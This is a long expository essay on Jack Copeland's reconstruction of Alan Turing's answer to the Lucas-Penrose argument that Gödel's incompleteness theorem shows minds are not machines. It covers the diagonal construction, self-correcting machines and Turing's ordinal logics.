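# Jack Copeland on Turing's Answer to the Gödelian Argument against Machine Minds

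## The argument from Gödel's theorem that minds are not machines

The Gödelian argument concludes that the human mind is not a computing machine. It starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, on the limits of what axioms can prove about arithmetic. Its best-known defenders are the Oxford philosopher J.R. Lucas and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. In *The Mathematical Objection*, Copeland (2008) claims that Alan Turing, the founder of the theory of computation, had already stated the argument as an objection to machine intelligence and sketched an answer by 1950. He also claims, as he did in 1998 in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*, that Penrose's version proves too much, because the same reasoning would also rule out the mind being a machine more powerful than any computer.

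Jack Copeland is a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, where he directs the Turing Archive for the History of Computing. The chair of the American Philosophical Association's committee on philosophy and computers called him "the worldwide expert on Alan Turing" (APA, *B. Jack Copeland Awarded the 2017 Barwise Prize*, 2018).

### Formal systems and Turing machines

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. The axioms are starting formulae, usually obvious ones, such as the formula stating that no natural number comes before 0 (Wesley Wrigley, *Gödel and the nature of the mind*). The rules let us derive new formulae from the axioms, and any formula we can derive this way is a theorem. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, which has a few axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction.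 This principle says that if something is true of 0, and is true of the next number whenever it is true of a given number, then it is true of every natural number.

A system is consistent if it never proves both a formula and its negation, and sound if all its theorems are true. Soundness is the stronger condition, since a consistent system can prove something false. An inconsistent system is useless, because in classical logic every formula follows from a contradiction, including "0 = 1".

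Gödel coded formulae and proofs as numbers, so that a formula about numbers can also be about what a system proves. For a given system S, he could then build a formula G, called the Gödel sentence of S, which amounts to the claim that G has no proof in S. If S proved G, it would also prove that G has a proof, because checking a proof is routine arithmetic. But that is the negation of G, so S would be inconsistent. So if S is consistent, G has no proof in S and is therefore true. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, states the modern form of this first incompleteness theorem for every extension of Peano arithmetic whose axioms a machine can recognise. Showing that S also cannot prove the negation of G requires a condition stronger than consistency, but the argument about minds does not use that half of the theorem.

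A Turing machine is the abstract computer that Turing described in 1936. It follows a finite table of instructions and works on an unlimited tape. Copeland counts six basic operations: move the tape one square left, move it one square right, read a symbol, write a symbol, change state, and halt. Some machines never halt on some inputs. No Turing machine can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every Turing machine and input, whether the machine ever halts. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the logician Solomon Feferman notes that one can recast any theorem-generating machine as a formal system, and vice versa.

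### The diagonal construction

Penrose states the theorem in terms of halting, which makes the proof only a few lines long. C_q(n) is the computation that the q-th Turing machine carries out on the number n. Many mathematical questions amount to whether such a computation runs for ever. For example, a machine that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will run for ever if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Suppose someone has a mechanical procedure F for establishing facts of this kind.

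1. F takes a pair of numbers (q,n), and its halting counts as the verdict that C_q(n) never halts. Assume that F is sound, so that F(q,n) halts only when C_q(n) never halts.
2. Give F the same number twice. F(n,n) depends on the single number n, so some machine on the list of Turing machines carries out exactly this computation. Let k be its place on the list. Then C_k(n) is F(n,n), for every n.
3. Let n be k. Then C_k(k) is F(k,k), one computation under two names.
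4. Suppose that F(k,k) halts. Since F is sound, C_k(k) never halts. But C_k(k) is F(k,k), which halts by supposition. This is a contradiction, so F(k,k) does not halt.
5. Therefore C_k(k) never halts, and F never delivers the verdict that it does not.

Step 4 depends on the soundness of F. If F were unsound, it might halt on (k,k), and its verdict would then be false, because C_k(k) would halt too. The construction therefore proves only that if F is sound, C_k(k) never halts. Anyone who wants to assert unconditionally that C_k(k) never halts must first know that F is sound.

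It follows that no machine can solve the halting problem. Such a machine could be used to build an F that halts in every case where C_q(n) does not, but the construction shows that a sound F always misses at least one such case. The argument is also closely linked to Gödel's own version because, as Feferman explains, a system that contains Peano arithmetic is sound for statements of the form "this computation never halts" exactly when it is consistent.

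### Lucas's contest and Penrose's conclusion

The idea that a mathematician can outdo any such machine is older than Lucas. The pioneering logician Emil Post wrote in 1941 that given any such machine "we could prove a theorem it does not prove". Copeland dates Post's idea to 1921, while Stanisław Krajewski, in the opening survey of *Humans, Machines, and Gödel* (2020), a special issue of the Polish journal *Studia Semiotyczne*, reports that Post claimed to have had it in 1924. Both dates are earlier than Gödel's publication. Post also came to doubt that the argument shows man is not a machine. He wrote that it shows only that man cannot build a machine which does all the thinking he can. Turing set out the objection in print in 1950, calling it the Mathematical Objection.

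Lucas (1961) went further than earlier writers by presenting the argument as a refutation. *Minds, Machines and Gödel* begins from the premise that a machine is a concrete instance of a formal system. It has a definite number of types of operation and initial assumptions, which one could write down as rules and axioms. The arithmetical truths that the machine can produce are then the theorems of that system. The system's Gödel sentence is not among them, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is true. Lucas concludes that the machine is not an adequate model of that person's mind.

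Lucas compares the dispute to a game. The mechanist moves first by proposing a definite machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas answers with the machine's Gödel sentence. The mechanist may add that sentence to the axioms, but the new machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. He may even build in an operator that adds Gödel sentences endlessly, but some finite rule must specify the whole infinite series, and the system that includes this rule also has a Gödel sentence. Lucas admits that machines outdo people in many respects, and he does not claim that minds are better. He argues that one difference, however trivial, is enough to show that the proposed machine is not the mind, and he thought that this also refuted Turing's answer.

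In *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect*, the text of a 1990 lecture, Lucas (2003) acknowledges that he needs a different kind of argument to get from the defeat of each machine offered so far to the defeat of all of them. He has a hard negative argument against any particular machine, but for the general claim he has what he calls a "hand-waving positive argument", that a mind which has got the hang of the method can always adapt it to the next case.

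Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Lucas (2003) observes in *The Gödelian Argument* that Penrose considers the activity of all the world's mathematicians together, rather than the individual mind. Suppose that they settled questions about halting by some procedure F, and could know that F is sound, meaning that it never yields a falsehood. They could then use the construction to conclude that C_k(k) never halts. F cannot establish this, so F is not their whole method. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not ascertain mathematical truth by a procedure they could know to be sound.

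This conclusion is much more guarded than Lucas's. It allows that mathematicians may follow an unsound procedure, or a sound one that they cannot tell is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers (Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics*) accepts the conclusion and sees no threat in it to artificial intelligence. If a sound system captures human reasoning, we should expect people to be unable to see that it is consistent, especially if it is as complicated as a brain. Penrose tries to rule this out by arguing that people could inspect the axioms and rules of F one at a time, and would not be relying on any rule they found dubious. Chalmers replies that F might be a simulation of an entire brain. It could still be rewritten as axioms and rules, but those rules might be as hard to assess as the brain was.

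*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which does not require anyone to inspect F. Suppose a mathematician knows that she is sound and assumes that F captures her reasoning. She can infer that F is sound, and that F′, which is F plus the assumption that she is F, is sound too. She therefore accepts the Gödel sentence of F′. But under her assumption she can conclude only what F′ can prove, and F′ cannot prove that sentence. Chalmers takes this argument more seriously, but attributes the contradiction to the premise that she knows she is sound. He derives a similar contradiction without assuming that the reasoner is a machine, only that she can do arithmetic, can reason about her own beliefs, and is unshakably certain of her own consistency.

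### The objection from consistency

Doubts about consistency had met the Gödelian argument from the start. When Lucas first tried it out on the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in a bar in Princeton, Putnam objected that nobody can know a Gödel sentence to be true without knowing that the system is consistent. One can make the point exact. Let Con(S) be the arithmetical formula that expresses the consistency of S. Feferman gives the relevant result, which is that Peano arithmetic already proves the conditional

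Con(S) → G.

A machine whose system S includes Peano arithmetic can therefore also prove that if S is consistent, its Gödel sentence G is true. But if the machine is consistent, it cannot prove Con(S), the statement that S is consistent, because G would follow in one step. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. So far, the mathematician and the machine have both established the conditional, and neither has established G. According to Putnam, as Lucas reports him, the argument slides from "I can see that if the system is consistent, G is true" to "if the system is consistent, I can see that G is true". Only the second claim would distinguish a mind from a machine.

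Paul Benacerraf raised another difficulty in 1967, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* summarises. Constructing a system's Gödel sentence requires understanding the system rather well, and the system a human mind embodies may be far too complex for any human to understand. On this view, the Gödelian argument shows at most that either no formal system encodes all of human arithmetical ability, or people cannot comprehend the axioms of any system that does.

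Lucas had already given part of his reply in 1961. People do contradict themselves, but their contradictions are "mistakes rather than set policies", and they withdraw one side when they notice the conflict. An inconsistent machine would affirm every statement, which nobody does. Giving the machine a rule for suppressing contradictions, such as throwing out the longer of two conflicting proofs, would not help, because it would then use a form of inference on one occasion and refuse it on the next merely for convenience. Lucas concludes that any plausible model of a mind must be consistent. Gödel's second theorem rules out only a proof of consistency from inside the system. One can argue for consistency from outside, and Lucas cites Gerhard Gentzen's proof for Peano arithmetic, though he concedes that the principles Gentzen used are open to question.

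In his later lectures, Lucas puts the burden on the mechanist with a test modelled on Oxford's two public examinations. If the mechanist will not vouch for the machine's consistency, the machine fails the first examination and nobody need take it seriously as a model of a mind. If he will, it fails the second, because Lucas then knows that its Gödel sentence is true and that the machine cannot prove it. The mechanist may instead say only whether the machine would prove its Gödel sentence. If it would, it is inconsistent. If it would not, there is at least one sentence it does not prove, so it is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true.

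Lucas's argument works well against a mechanist who produces a particular machine and vouches for its consistency. It is much weaker against one who claims only that some machine is equivalent to the mind. Lucas calls that claim vacuous, but it could be true even if nobody could identify the machine or certify its consistency. Lucas also relies on the mechanist's word that the machine is consistent. Chalmers remarks, against Penrose, that a system can without contradiction learn from an outside source that it is consistent. If the machine is given the mechanist's word as a further premise, it too can infer the Gödel sentence it could not prove before, though Lucas would answer that it is then a different machine.

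Roman Kossak reports in his preface to the Studia Semiotyczne issue that the logic community has rejected the arguments of Lucas and Penrose after thorough analysis, and Krajewski calls this the dominant view among mathematical logicians. Cheng notes that logicians agree less about where the mistake lies. Some critics hold that people may be consistent machines without knowing it, and others that people may be inconsistent machines. Lucas has been encouraged by this disagreement, but Krajewski replies that the argument fails whether or not people are consistent.

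Krajewski also has a result that makes no assumption about whether humans are consistent. Suppose that a mechanical method assigns to every consistent machine a sentence which that machine does not prove. Then the set of all sentences the method yields is inconsistent. If the set were consistent, some consistent machine would list exactly those sentences. The method would then have to assign that machine a sentence missing from its list, but every sentence the method assigns is on the list. The inconsistency arises from inconsistent machines, which no mechanical test can filter out beforehand. The result counts against Lucas only to the extent that his way of answering each new machine is mechanical, and he has always denied that it is.

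## Turing's answer as Copeland reconstructs it

Turing never set out a full reply to the Mathematical Objection in one place. Copeland assembles one from remarks Turing made over fifteen years. Turing was writing about the need for ever new mathematical methods in 1936, twenty-five years before Lucas published his argument. The early texts are about mathematics, and only those from 1947 onwards discuss whether a machine could be intelligent. Copeland (2004) reprints most of them in *The Essential Turing*, with his own introductions.

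### New methods and many machines, 1936 to 1940

In *On Computable Numbers*, the 1936 paper that introduced his machines, Turing calls a number satisfactory if it codes a machine that prints infinitely many digits. He defines a sequence δ whose n-th digit is 1 if n is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. No Turing machine can compute δ, for much the same reason that none can solve the halting problem. Turing adds that it may be possible, "so far as we know at present", to calculate any given number of digits of δ, "but not by a uniform process". After enough digits, "an essentially new method is necessary".

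For any finite stretch of δ, there is trivially a machine that prints it, since one can write those digits into the machine's table. The hard part is finding the right digits. Copeland takes Turing to envisage a human mathematician who finds them by creating new methods. But Turing does not mention a mathematician in his remark, and he claims only that nobody had ruled the possibility out. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges makes the purely mathematical point that a problem such as telling whether a proposition is provable requires "infinitely many different methods".

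Turing returned to the subject in about 1940, in two letters to Max Newman, the Cambridge mathematician whose lectures had led to the 1936 paper. In them he states incompleteness as the fact that one cannot expect a system to "cover all possible methods of proof", whereas logicians usually state it as the existence of true statements that a system cannot prove. He also distinguishes ingenuity from intuition. Suppose he is searching a long list of formulae for one with a certain property, and a bystander writes one down and says "try that". If the formula passes a routine check, the bystander has shown ingenuity. Given a method of checking, a long enough search could in theory replace ingenuity. But since no single system covers every method of proof, mathematicians need many methods of checking, and Turing had this in mind when he wrote his 1939 paper on ordinal logics.

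In the second letter, Turing answers Newman's remark that formal logic must be about proofs "which can be checked on a machine". He finds this too close to David Hilbert's programme of putting mathematics on a single formal footing. He writes that if there is one fixed machine, we must resign ourselves to never solving some problems. He prefers to imagine different machines that allow different sets of proofs. By choosing a suitable machine, we can make provability approximate truth "as well as you please", and the choice "involves intuition".

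Copeland calls this Turing's multi-machine picture of mathematics, in which intuition selects the machine "and the rest is mechanical". This slightly simplifies the letter, where Turing adds that one may also go straight for the proof, which requires intuition too. Turing does not say in the letter that the mathematician is a machine.

### Mistakes, 1947 to 1951

In February 1947 Turing gave a lecture on the Automatic Computing Engine, the electronic computer he had designed for the National Physical Laboratory. Near the end he raised an objection to the idea of an intelligent machine. For certain logical systems, no machine can separate the provable formulae from the unprovable ones, so a machine built for this purpose must sometimes fail to answer. According to the objection, a mathematician would instead look for new methods of proof, and ought eventually to reach a decision about any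 formula.

Turing asks for "fair play" for the machine. He suggests that we could arrange for it to give an occasional wrong answer instead of no answer. Mathematicians also blunder when they try out new techniques, and we give them another chance. He concludes that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", and that the theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible.

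The 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, also written for the Laboratory, gives the same reply in one sentence: the argument from Gödel's theorem rests on the condition that the machine must not make mistakes, and "this is not a requirement for intelligence". Turing illustrates this with a story about the mathematician Gauss as a schoolboy. When Gauss was told to add 15 + 18 + 21 + … + 54, he wrote down 483 at once, because he had seen that the terms rise in equal steps and used a formula. Turing then imagines Gauss being given five such sums, followed by 23 + 34 + 45 + … + 100 + 112 + 122 + … + 199. Here the ninth term is 112, not the 111 that equal steps would give. Gauss might not notice, and would then answer 1,887 instead of 1,888. Duller children who added the terms one by one would probably not make this mistake.

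Turing discusses the Mathematical Objection most fully in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He imagines asking a machine whether some other machine, described in a standard form, will ever answer "Yes" to any question. If the machine described bears a certain simple relation to the one being questioned, the latter will answer wrongly or not at all. Turing's "short answer" to the objection is that nobody has proved that the human intellect is free of such limits.

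Turing does not think this settles the matter, because we still feel superior when we catch a machine in an error. He accepts that the feeling is genuine, but says we give too many wrong answers ourselves to take much pride in it. We have also beaten only one machine, and there is no question of "triumphing simultaneously over all machines". Turing writes that whichever machine we pick, some person might outdo it, but that other machines might in turn be "cleverer again, and so on".

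A Turing machine can make mistakes even though it always follows its table. Later in the same paper, Turing distinguishes errors of functioning from errors of conclusion. An error of functioning is a mechanical or electrical fault, which an abstract machine cannot have. An error of conclusion occurs when the machine types a false proposition. A machine that works perfectly can do this, for instance if its table makes it generalise from past cases.

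In about 1951 Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a BBC radio programme in Manchester. In it he says that the danger of error is "an unavoidable corollary" of the mathematician's power of sometimes hitting upon an entirely new method. He predicts machines that will sometimes make mistakes and sometimes make "new and very interesting statements". Such a machine's true statements must be more frequent than its false ones. It would not be enough to produce every truth eventually, because a machine that printed all possible statements would do that and be worthless. Some machine proofs of 2026 bear out his prediction of new methods, though they do not change the limits of any fixed machine. One is the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-open question about the difficulty of approximation, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

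Copeland attributes to Turing a cautious form of rationalistic optimism, the belief that the human mind can in principle settle every mathematical question. Part of his evidence is Turing's statement in the 1948 report that human intelligence "seems to be able to find methods of ever increasing power", but that statement belongs to a list of objections that Turing then tries to refute. Copeland also quotes a similar passage from the 1947 lecture to show the importance Turing gave to learning new methods, but he omits its closing words, "This would be the argument". The talk of about 1951 is better evidence, because there Turing says in his own voice that any theorem-proving machine will fail in some cases where a mathematician would be able to answer.

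### A machine that corrects itself

Turing never worked out mathematically how tolerating wrong answers could help. Hilary Putnam and E. Mark Gold did so in separate papers in 1965. In an example based on their idea, a machine reports whether any given machine halts by running that machine step by step. It displays "never halts" until the given machine halts, and "halts" from then on.

One puzzle in Turing's 1950 paper is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Suppose machine A tries 51, 52, 53 and so on, and halts if it finds such a number. Machine B does the same starting from 82. While A tries its first thirty numbers, the verdict on it is "never halts", which is wrong. The thirty-first number is 81, the square of 8 + 1, so A halts and the verdict changes. The verdict on B is also "never halts", but it never changes, because no number above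 81 has the property. After each machine has tried thirty numbers, the two verdicts are the same, so they don't show which machine will halt.

The reporting machine eventually gives the correct answer for every machine, and changes each answer at most once. This does not contradict the unsolvability of the halting problem, because a solution would have to give a final answer in every case, and the answer "never halts" always remains open to revision. The diagonal construction also does not apply, because it needs a procedure that signals, by halting, that a computation never halts.

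A mathematician can do better with machine B by proving that it never halts. The digits of a five-digit number add up to at most 45, and 45² is only 2,025, so no five-digit number has the property. For longer numbers, the square falls even further short, and the shorter ones can be checked quickly. Another machine could find this proof too, but no sound machine can find such a proof for every computation that never halts. A machine that is allowed to make mistakes can eventually get every case right, but that doesn't give anyone a way to know when its answer is final.

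In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose grants that mathematicians make errors, but holds that these can be corrected by standards mathematicians themselves accept. His argument concerns what they can in principle establish beyond doubt. That is a good reply to anyone who merely points out that mathematicians make mistakes. But the reporting machine also corrects all its errors, and in general there is still no point at which anyone could know that none are left. So Penrose needs a body of results that mathematicians could know to be sound, which correctability alone doesn't provide.

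He can fairly say that a proof, unlike a running guess, gives this kind of assurance. The difficulty then moves to the methods of proof, where Turing had placed the risk. Peano arithmetic proves neither its Gödel sentence G nor the negation of G. Adding G as an axiom produces a sound system, while adding the negation produces one that contains a falsehood but is still consistent, so no contradiction will ever expose the mistake. In this case we can choose G because we trust Peano arithmetic. With a really new axiom, we may have no comparable basis for choosing.

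### From one machine to another

Copeland combines the many machines of Turing's letters with the learning machines of his later texts into a multi-machine picture of mind. On this picture, to call a mind a Turing machine means that at every stage of its development some Turing machine is equivalent to it, though not the same one throughout. For any Turing machine T, some stage of some mind may be cleverer than T, but that stage could still be a Turing machine itself. Copeland says this "seems" to be Turing's answer, and the definition is Copeland's own.

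The Gödelian argument assumes that the mind is equivalent to a particular machine T and derives a contradiction. On Copeland's picture, the contradiction shows only that the mind is not T at the stage where it defeats T. Turing's remark about cleverer and cleverer machines fits this picture well, though he was comparing different people with different machines and did not mention stages of one mind.

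In his post-war texts, Turing describes several ways a machine might change. In the simplest case that Copeland considers, a human teacher gives the machine a better method whenever it gets a problem wrong. The new method alters the machine's table of instructions, which makes it a different Turing machine. The machine might also search for better methods itself and replace its old instructions with them. In 1947 Turing imagined a computer whose instructions had changed "out of all recognition" after some time in operation. He compared it to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work.

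In the radio talk Turing describes how such a machine would be educated. It keeps a record of everything it has said, been told, or done in its games, indexed so that it can look up similar situations and how they turned out. A schoolmaster who knows nothing of its inner workings trains it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Turing also wants to give it a tape of random digits to use in its choices, so that its experiences do not completely determine its behaviour. In 1950 he gives a practical reason for the randomness. Learning is a search for behaviour that will satisfy the teacher, and where many solutions exist, a random search may find one sooner than a systematic search that starts in a region with none.

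In the 1948 report, Turing calls talk of a machine changing itself "a nonsensical form of phraseology", though a convenient one. A machine in the abstract sense is a fixed relation between each configuration and the next, so it cannot change over time. If a computer rewrites its stored instructions according to its own rules, the rules and the rewriting belong to one machine. But Turing says that interference from outside, such as a teacher's correction, probably does change the machine. In 1950 he explains that the rules which change in learning are of a less pretentious kind, with "only an ephemeral validity", and compares them to the Constitution of the United States. Copeland's phrase "different instruction table, different Turing machine" leaves out this distinction.

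Copeland presents two further steps as guesses about what Turing might have said. The first responds to what Gödel called a "sharp result". Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that incompleteness alone does not show that the mind is not a machine, but that incompleteness combined with rationalistic optimism does. Copeland suggests that Turing might have given Gödel and Penrose the same answer he once gave Newman, that the difficulty disappears "if you think of various machines". Turing wrote those words about checking proofs, and he died long before Gödel or Penrose could have heard them as a reply. The second guess is that Turing might have attributed anything uncomputable in a mind's development to randomness.

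*On mind & Turing's machines* (Sieg, 2006) gives some support to Copeland's first guess. Sieg argues that the deeper disagreement between Gödel and Turing is about the nature of machines. Gödel treated the brain as a finite machine and finite machines as Turing machines, and Sieg asks whether it is at all plausible that a brain has the fixed structure and fixed program of a particular Turing machine.

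### Disputes over the reading

Hodges thinks that Turing changed his mind during the war. In a 1997 book, he argues that in 1939 Turing was open to the idea that the mind does something uncomputable in moments of intuition. Hodges guesses that Turing gave up this idea in about 1941, after the success against the German navy's Enigma cipher showed him how much people and machines could achieve by following mechanical methods "unthinkingly". From then on, in Hodges's view, Turing believed that computable operations were enough for everything the brain does.

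Copeland replies that there is "no textual evidence whatever" for such a change. He also asked Peter Hilton, a mathematician and close friend of Turing's who worked with him on naval Enigma. Hilton answered that if Turing's thinking was changing so dramatically, "he concealed the fact very effectively", and he denied that the codebreakers had worked unthinkingly. His testimony counts against the story about Enigma, but he could report only what Turing let his colleagues see. The texts are stronger evidence, because the idea of moving from machine to machine is already in the letters of about 1940 and fits the later work on learning. However, they do not settle what Turing thought intuition was. As Copeland acknowledges, Turing left it unexplained before the war, and the word disappears from his writing on the mind afterwards.

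Much of Copeland's reading had appeared earlier in Piccinini's *Alan Turing and the Mathematical Objection* (2003). On Piccinini's account, Turing held that people can invent new rules and methods of proof without limit, so a human mathematician's output is not a computable sequence. A computer could overcome the limits of its initial program in the same way, by learning or discovering new rules. Copeland credits Piccinini with discussing the 1936 remark and drawing attention to the multi-machine picture, though not under that name. Piccinini attributes a firmer view to Turing than the hedged 1936 remark can support by itself.

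*Turing's Responses to Two Objections* (Abramson, 2008) disagrees with the emphasis on learning. Abramson argues that Turing's reply to the Mathematical Objection is straightforward, and counts Putnam's objection from consistency as an early example of the same reply. On his reading, learning machines belong to Turing's answer to another objection, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Turing took this objection from Ada Lovelace's notes on Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine.

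The 1950 paper supports Abramson. Turing answers the Mathematical Objection without mentioning learning, and when he later discusses learning machines, he remarks that Lovelace's view "appears strange" in light of them. In the 1947 lecture, too, before he reaches the argument from logic, he answers the complaint that computers can only do as they are told by describing machines that alter their own instructions. But he then continues his plea for fair play by pointing out that mathematicians have had long training and that a machine also needs contact with human beings.

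Copeland's main evidence is the radio talk, where Turing moves from the Mathematical Objection to learning within a page. In 2004 Copeland wrote that this "perhaps indicates" that learning is what ultimately defeats the objection. By 2008 he wrote that Turing "makes it clear" that learning is the crux of his reply. The earlier wording fits the talk better. Turing brings in learning there because a machine that kept making the same mistake and could not correct itself would be recognizable as a poor imitation of a mind.

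## Whether a changing mind escapes the argument

### Lucas's demand for a single machine

In 1961, Lucas answered Turing's remark about cleverer and cleverer machines. He accepts that whenever a mind beats one machine, another machine could answer the question on which the first machine failed. He calls this irrelevant. For mechanism to be true, he writes, there must be "a single model, which can do everything the mind can do". So he thinks a mind need only beat whichever machine the mechanist picks, not all machines at once.

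This is a good reply to anyone who claims that one machine matches a mind throughout its life, but Copeland's multi-machine view does not require that claim. To derive a contradiction from this view, Lucas needs a single stage of the mind to be equivalent to a machine T and also to establish T's Gödel sentence. Copeland can say that a mind that establishes the sentence has already moved on to a later stage.

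Lucas thinks a mind needs no later stage. He argues that a machine cannot take its own performance into account "without thereby becoming a different machine", the old machine with a new part, whereas a conscious being can reflect on itself and criticise what it does, and "no extra part is required". So he and Copeland disagree about whether a mind that sees the truth of a new Gödel sentence is using a power it already had or has gained a new one. Gödel's theorem does not settle this, and Lucas himself remarks that his thesis here becomes more a matter of conceptual analysis than of mathematical discovery.

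However, Copeland's answer works only if the mind really changes. The Gödelian argument compares what minds and machines could do with unlimited time, not what they have done so far. If a mind would eventually reach the new Gödel sentence by rules it already follows, then it was always able to reach that sentence and has not become a different machine. In 1948, Turing called talk of a machine changing itself nonsensical for the same reason.

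### Gödel's objection to a mechanical plan

In a conversation with Hao Wang that Copeland quotes, Gödel considered a race of theorem-proving machines that develops over time. He said that if the general plan of its development is mechanical, "the whole race can be summarised in one machine". The race could do what no single machine can only if that plan were not mechanical.

A simple series illustrates the point. Let S₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let each later system add the Gödel sentence of the one before:

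Sₙ₊₁ = Sₙ + the Gödel sentence of Sₙ.

Each system proves something that its predecessor could not. But constructing a Gödel sentence is routine, so a short program can write out the axioms of S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on without end. The program can also search for proofs in all these systems, spending a little time on each in turn, and so list the theorems of a combined system, S_ω, whose axioms are those of the whole series. Any proof uses only finitely many axioms, so every theorem of S_ω is already a theorem of some Sₙ. Since the series is sound, S_ω is consistent and has a true Gödel sentence that none of the systems proves. A mind with these systems as its stages would eventually prove more than any one machine in the series, but it would never prove that sentence.

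Lucas considers a machine, suggested by the logician Hartley Rogers, that is more like a learner. It adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture, as provisional axioms. If one of them leads to a contradiction, the machine drops it and adopts its negation. Lucas replies that the rules for adopting axioms still form one system, on which we can "set about doing a Gödel".

A mechanical plan does turn the series into one machine, as Gödel said, but his theorem may not apply to that machine's final verdicts if it can correct itself. The theorem applies to a set of statements that some machine can list, and a machine that withdraws statements does not thereby list the ones it will keep for ever. For example, the reporting machine based on Putnam's and Gold's idea ends up with the right verdict on every computation that never halts, although no Turing machine can list those computations.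 The final verdicts of a self-correcting machine can therefore include truths that no sound formal system captures in full.

### Rationalistic optimism and the sharp result

Gödel did not think that his theorem alone refuted mechanism. In a note to Wang in 1972, he allowed that a theorem-proving machine equivalent to mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it empirically, but he held that they could not prove it was equivalent, or even that all its theorems about numbers were correct.

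In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded from his incompleteness theorem that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or there are Diophantine problems that it can never solve. A Diophantine problem asks whether an equation has solutions in whole numbers. In Sieg's reconstruction of the reasoning, if a finite rule produces every axiom humans can find evident, and their rules of inference are also mechanical, then everything they can prove belongs to one formal system. By Gödel's second theorem, they cannot prove that this system is consistent. The statement that it is consistent corresponds to a Diophantine problem, which they therefore cannot solve.

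Rationalistic optimism holds that no question about numbers is unsolvable for us. Given the theorem, a mechanical mind would face questions about numbers that it could never decide. Together, these yield Gödel's "sharp result" that the mind is not mechanical. Copeland thinks Gödel was exactly right that the argument needs optimism as a premise, though Penrose at one point seems to give it up. Gödel also drew a conclusion about the soul, telling Wang that the brain is "a computing machine connected with a spirit", but Copeland takes the sharp result to show only that no single machine is equivalent to mathematical intuition.

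This allows a mind to pass through many machines, but optimism also restricts how it can do so. Let f(n) be the code of a Turing machine equivalent to the nth stage of a mind. Copeland says that f is not computable if rationalistic optimism is true. He does not spell out the derivation, but it is short.

1. Suppose that some Turing machine computes f. Then one can build a machine U that works out f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, runs all the machines with these codes side by side, and prints every theorem they print.
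2. U prints exactly what some stage of the mind can prove.
3. If no stage ever proves a falsehood, U's theorems are all true. U then has a true Gödel sentence that it never prints, and it never prints the negation either, because the negation is false.
4. So no stage ever settles this question, and optimism is false.

Turing's learners do make mistakes, so the assumption in step 3 may seem too strong. A weaker assumption is that, for every question, all stages from some point on give the right answer and none gives the wrong one. With f computable, such a mind could still get every halting question right in the end, as the reporting machine does, but it could not get all of arithmetic right. The logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. If f were computable, "from some stage on, every stage proves this sentence" could be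 written as an arithmetical formula, and that formula would pick out exactly the true sentences, contradicting Tarski's theorem. Copeland's conclusion therefore still holds when learners make mistakes, provided that optimism covers all arithmetical questions and not only those about halting.

The escape depends on a mind that never stops developing, because an actual person goes through finitely many stages, and any finite list of machines is trivially computable. Copeland explicitly assumes that the mind never dies, and also asks about an idealised community of mathematicians with unlimited paper, ink and time. He does not say whether the sequence of new methods this community would produce is computable. Since he treats optimism as an open question, he also leaves open whether f is computable.

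A mechanist who holds that the whole mind is a machine, and not just each of its stages, must therefore give up optimism about what that mind can settle. This position is consistent, and Turing's "short answer" of 1950 allows it. An optimist can keep the multi-machine picture, but must hold that something about how one stage follows another is uncomputable.

### Where Turing's ordinal logics put the difficulty

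In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing had already studied how far one can get by extending a formal system again and again. He continued a series like S₀, S₁, S₂ into the infinite using ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers. The first ordinal after all the finite numbers is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. To attach a system to an infinite ordinal, one needs a finite description of that ordinal, which Turing calls an ordinal formula. No mechanical method can tell which formulae are of this kind. Turing hoped to confine all the non-mechanical steps of a proof to recognising ordinal formulae.

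Turing succeeded for statements of the form "every number passes a certain routine test", which include every statement that a given computation never halts. For each true statement of this form, he found an extension at ω + 1 that proves it.

Aaronson (2011), in *What Alan T. did for his PhD*, explains the construction in terms of programs. His example uses machine B from the puzzle about sums of digits, which never halts. A program P writes out the axioms of a theory F, starting with Peano arithmetic and repeatedly adding the statement that the theory so far is consistent. P also runs B as it does this. If B ever halts, P adds the statement that F itself is consistent, which it can do because a program can refer to its own text. By Gödel's second theorem, F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, B never halts. This reasoning is simple enough to carry out within F, so F together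 with the axiom "F is consistent" proves that B never halts.

The new axiom helps only if one knows that it is true. If B did halt, F would be inconsistent and the axiom false, but the extended theory would still prove that B never halts, because it would prove everything. To trust the axiom, one must therefore already be sure that B never halts. Turing saw this, and wrote, "This completeness theorem as usual is of no value". The theorem showed that his method could prove Fermat's last theorem if it was true, but anyone who accepted the required formula as an ordinal formula would already be assuming Fermat's theorem.

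The choice of description matters more than the size of the ordinal. Turing called an ordinal logic invariant if different descriptions of the same ordinal always give the same theorems, and showed that with almost any reasonable notation "completeness is incompatible with invariance". Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger also point out in *Feferman Completeness* that the theorems of such a theory depend on the particular computable presentation of the ordinal.

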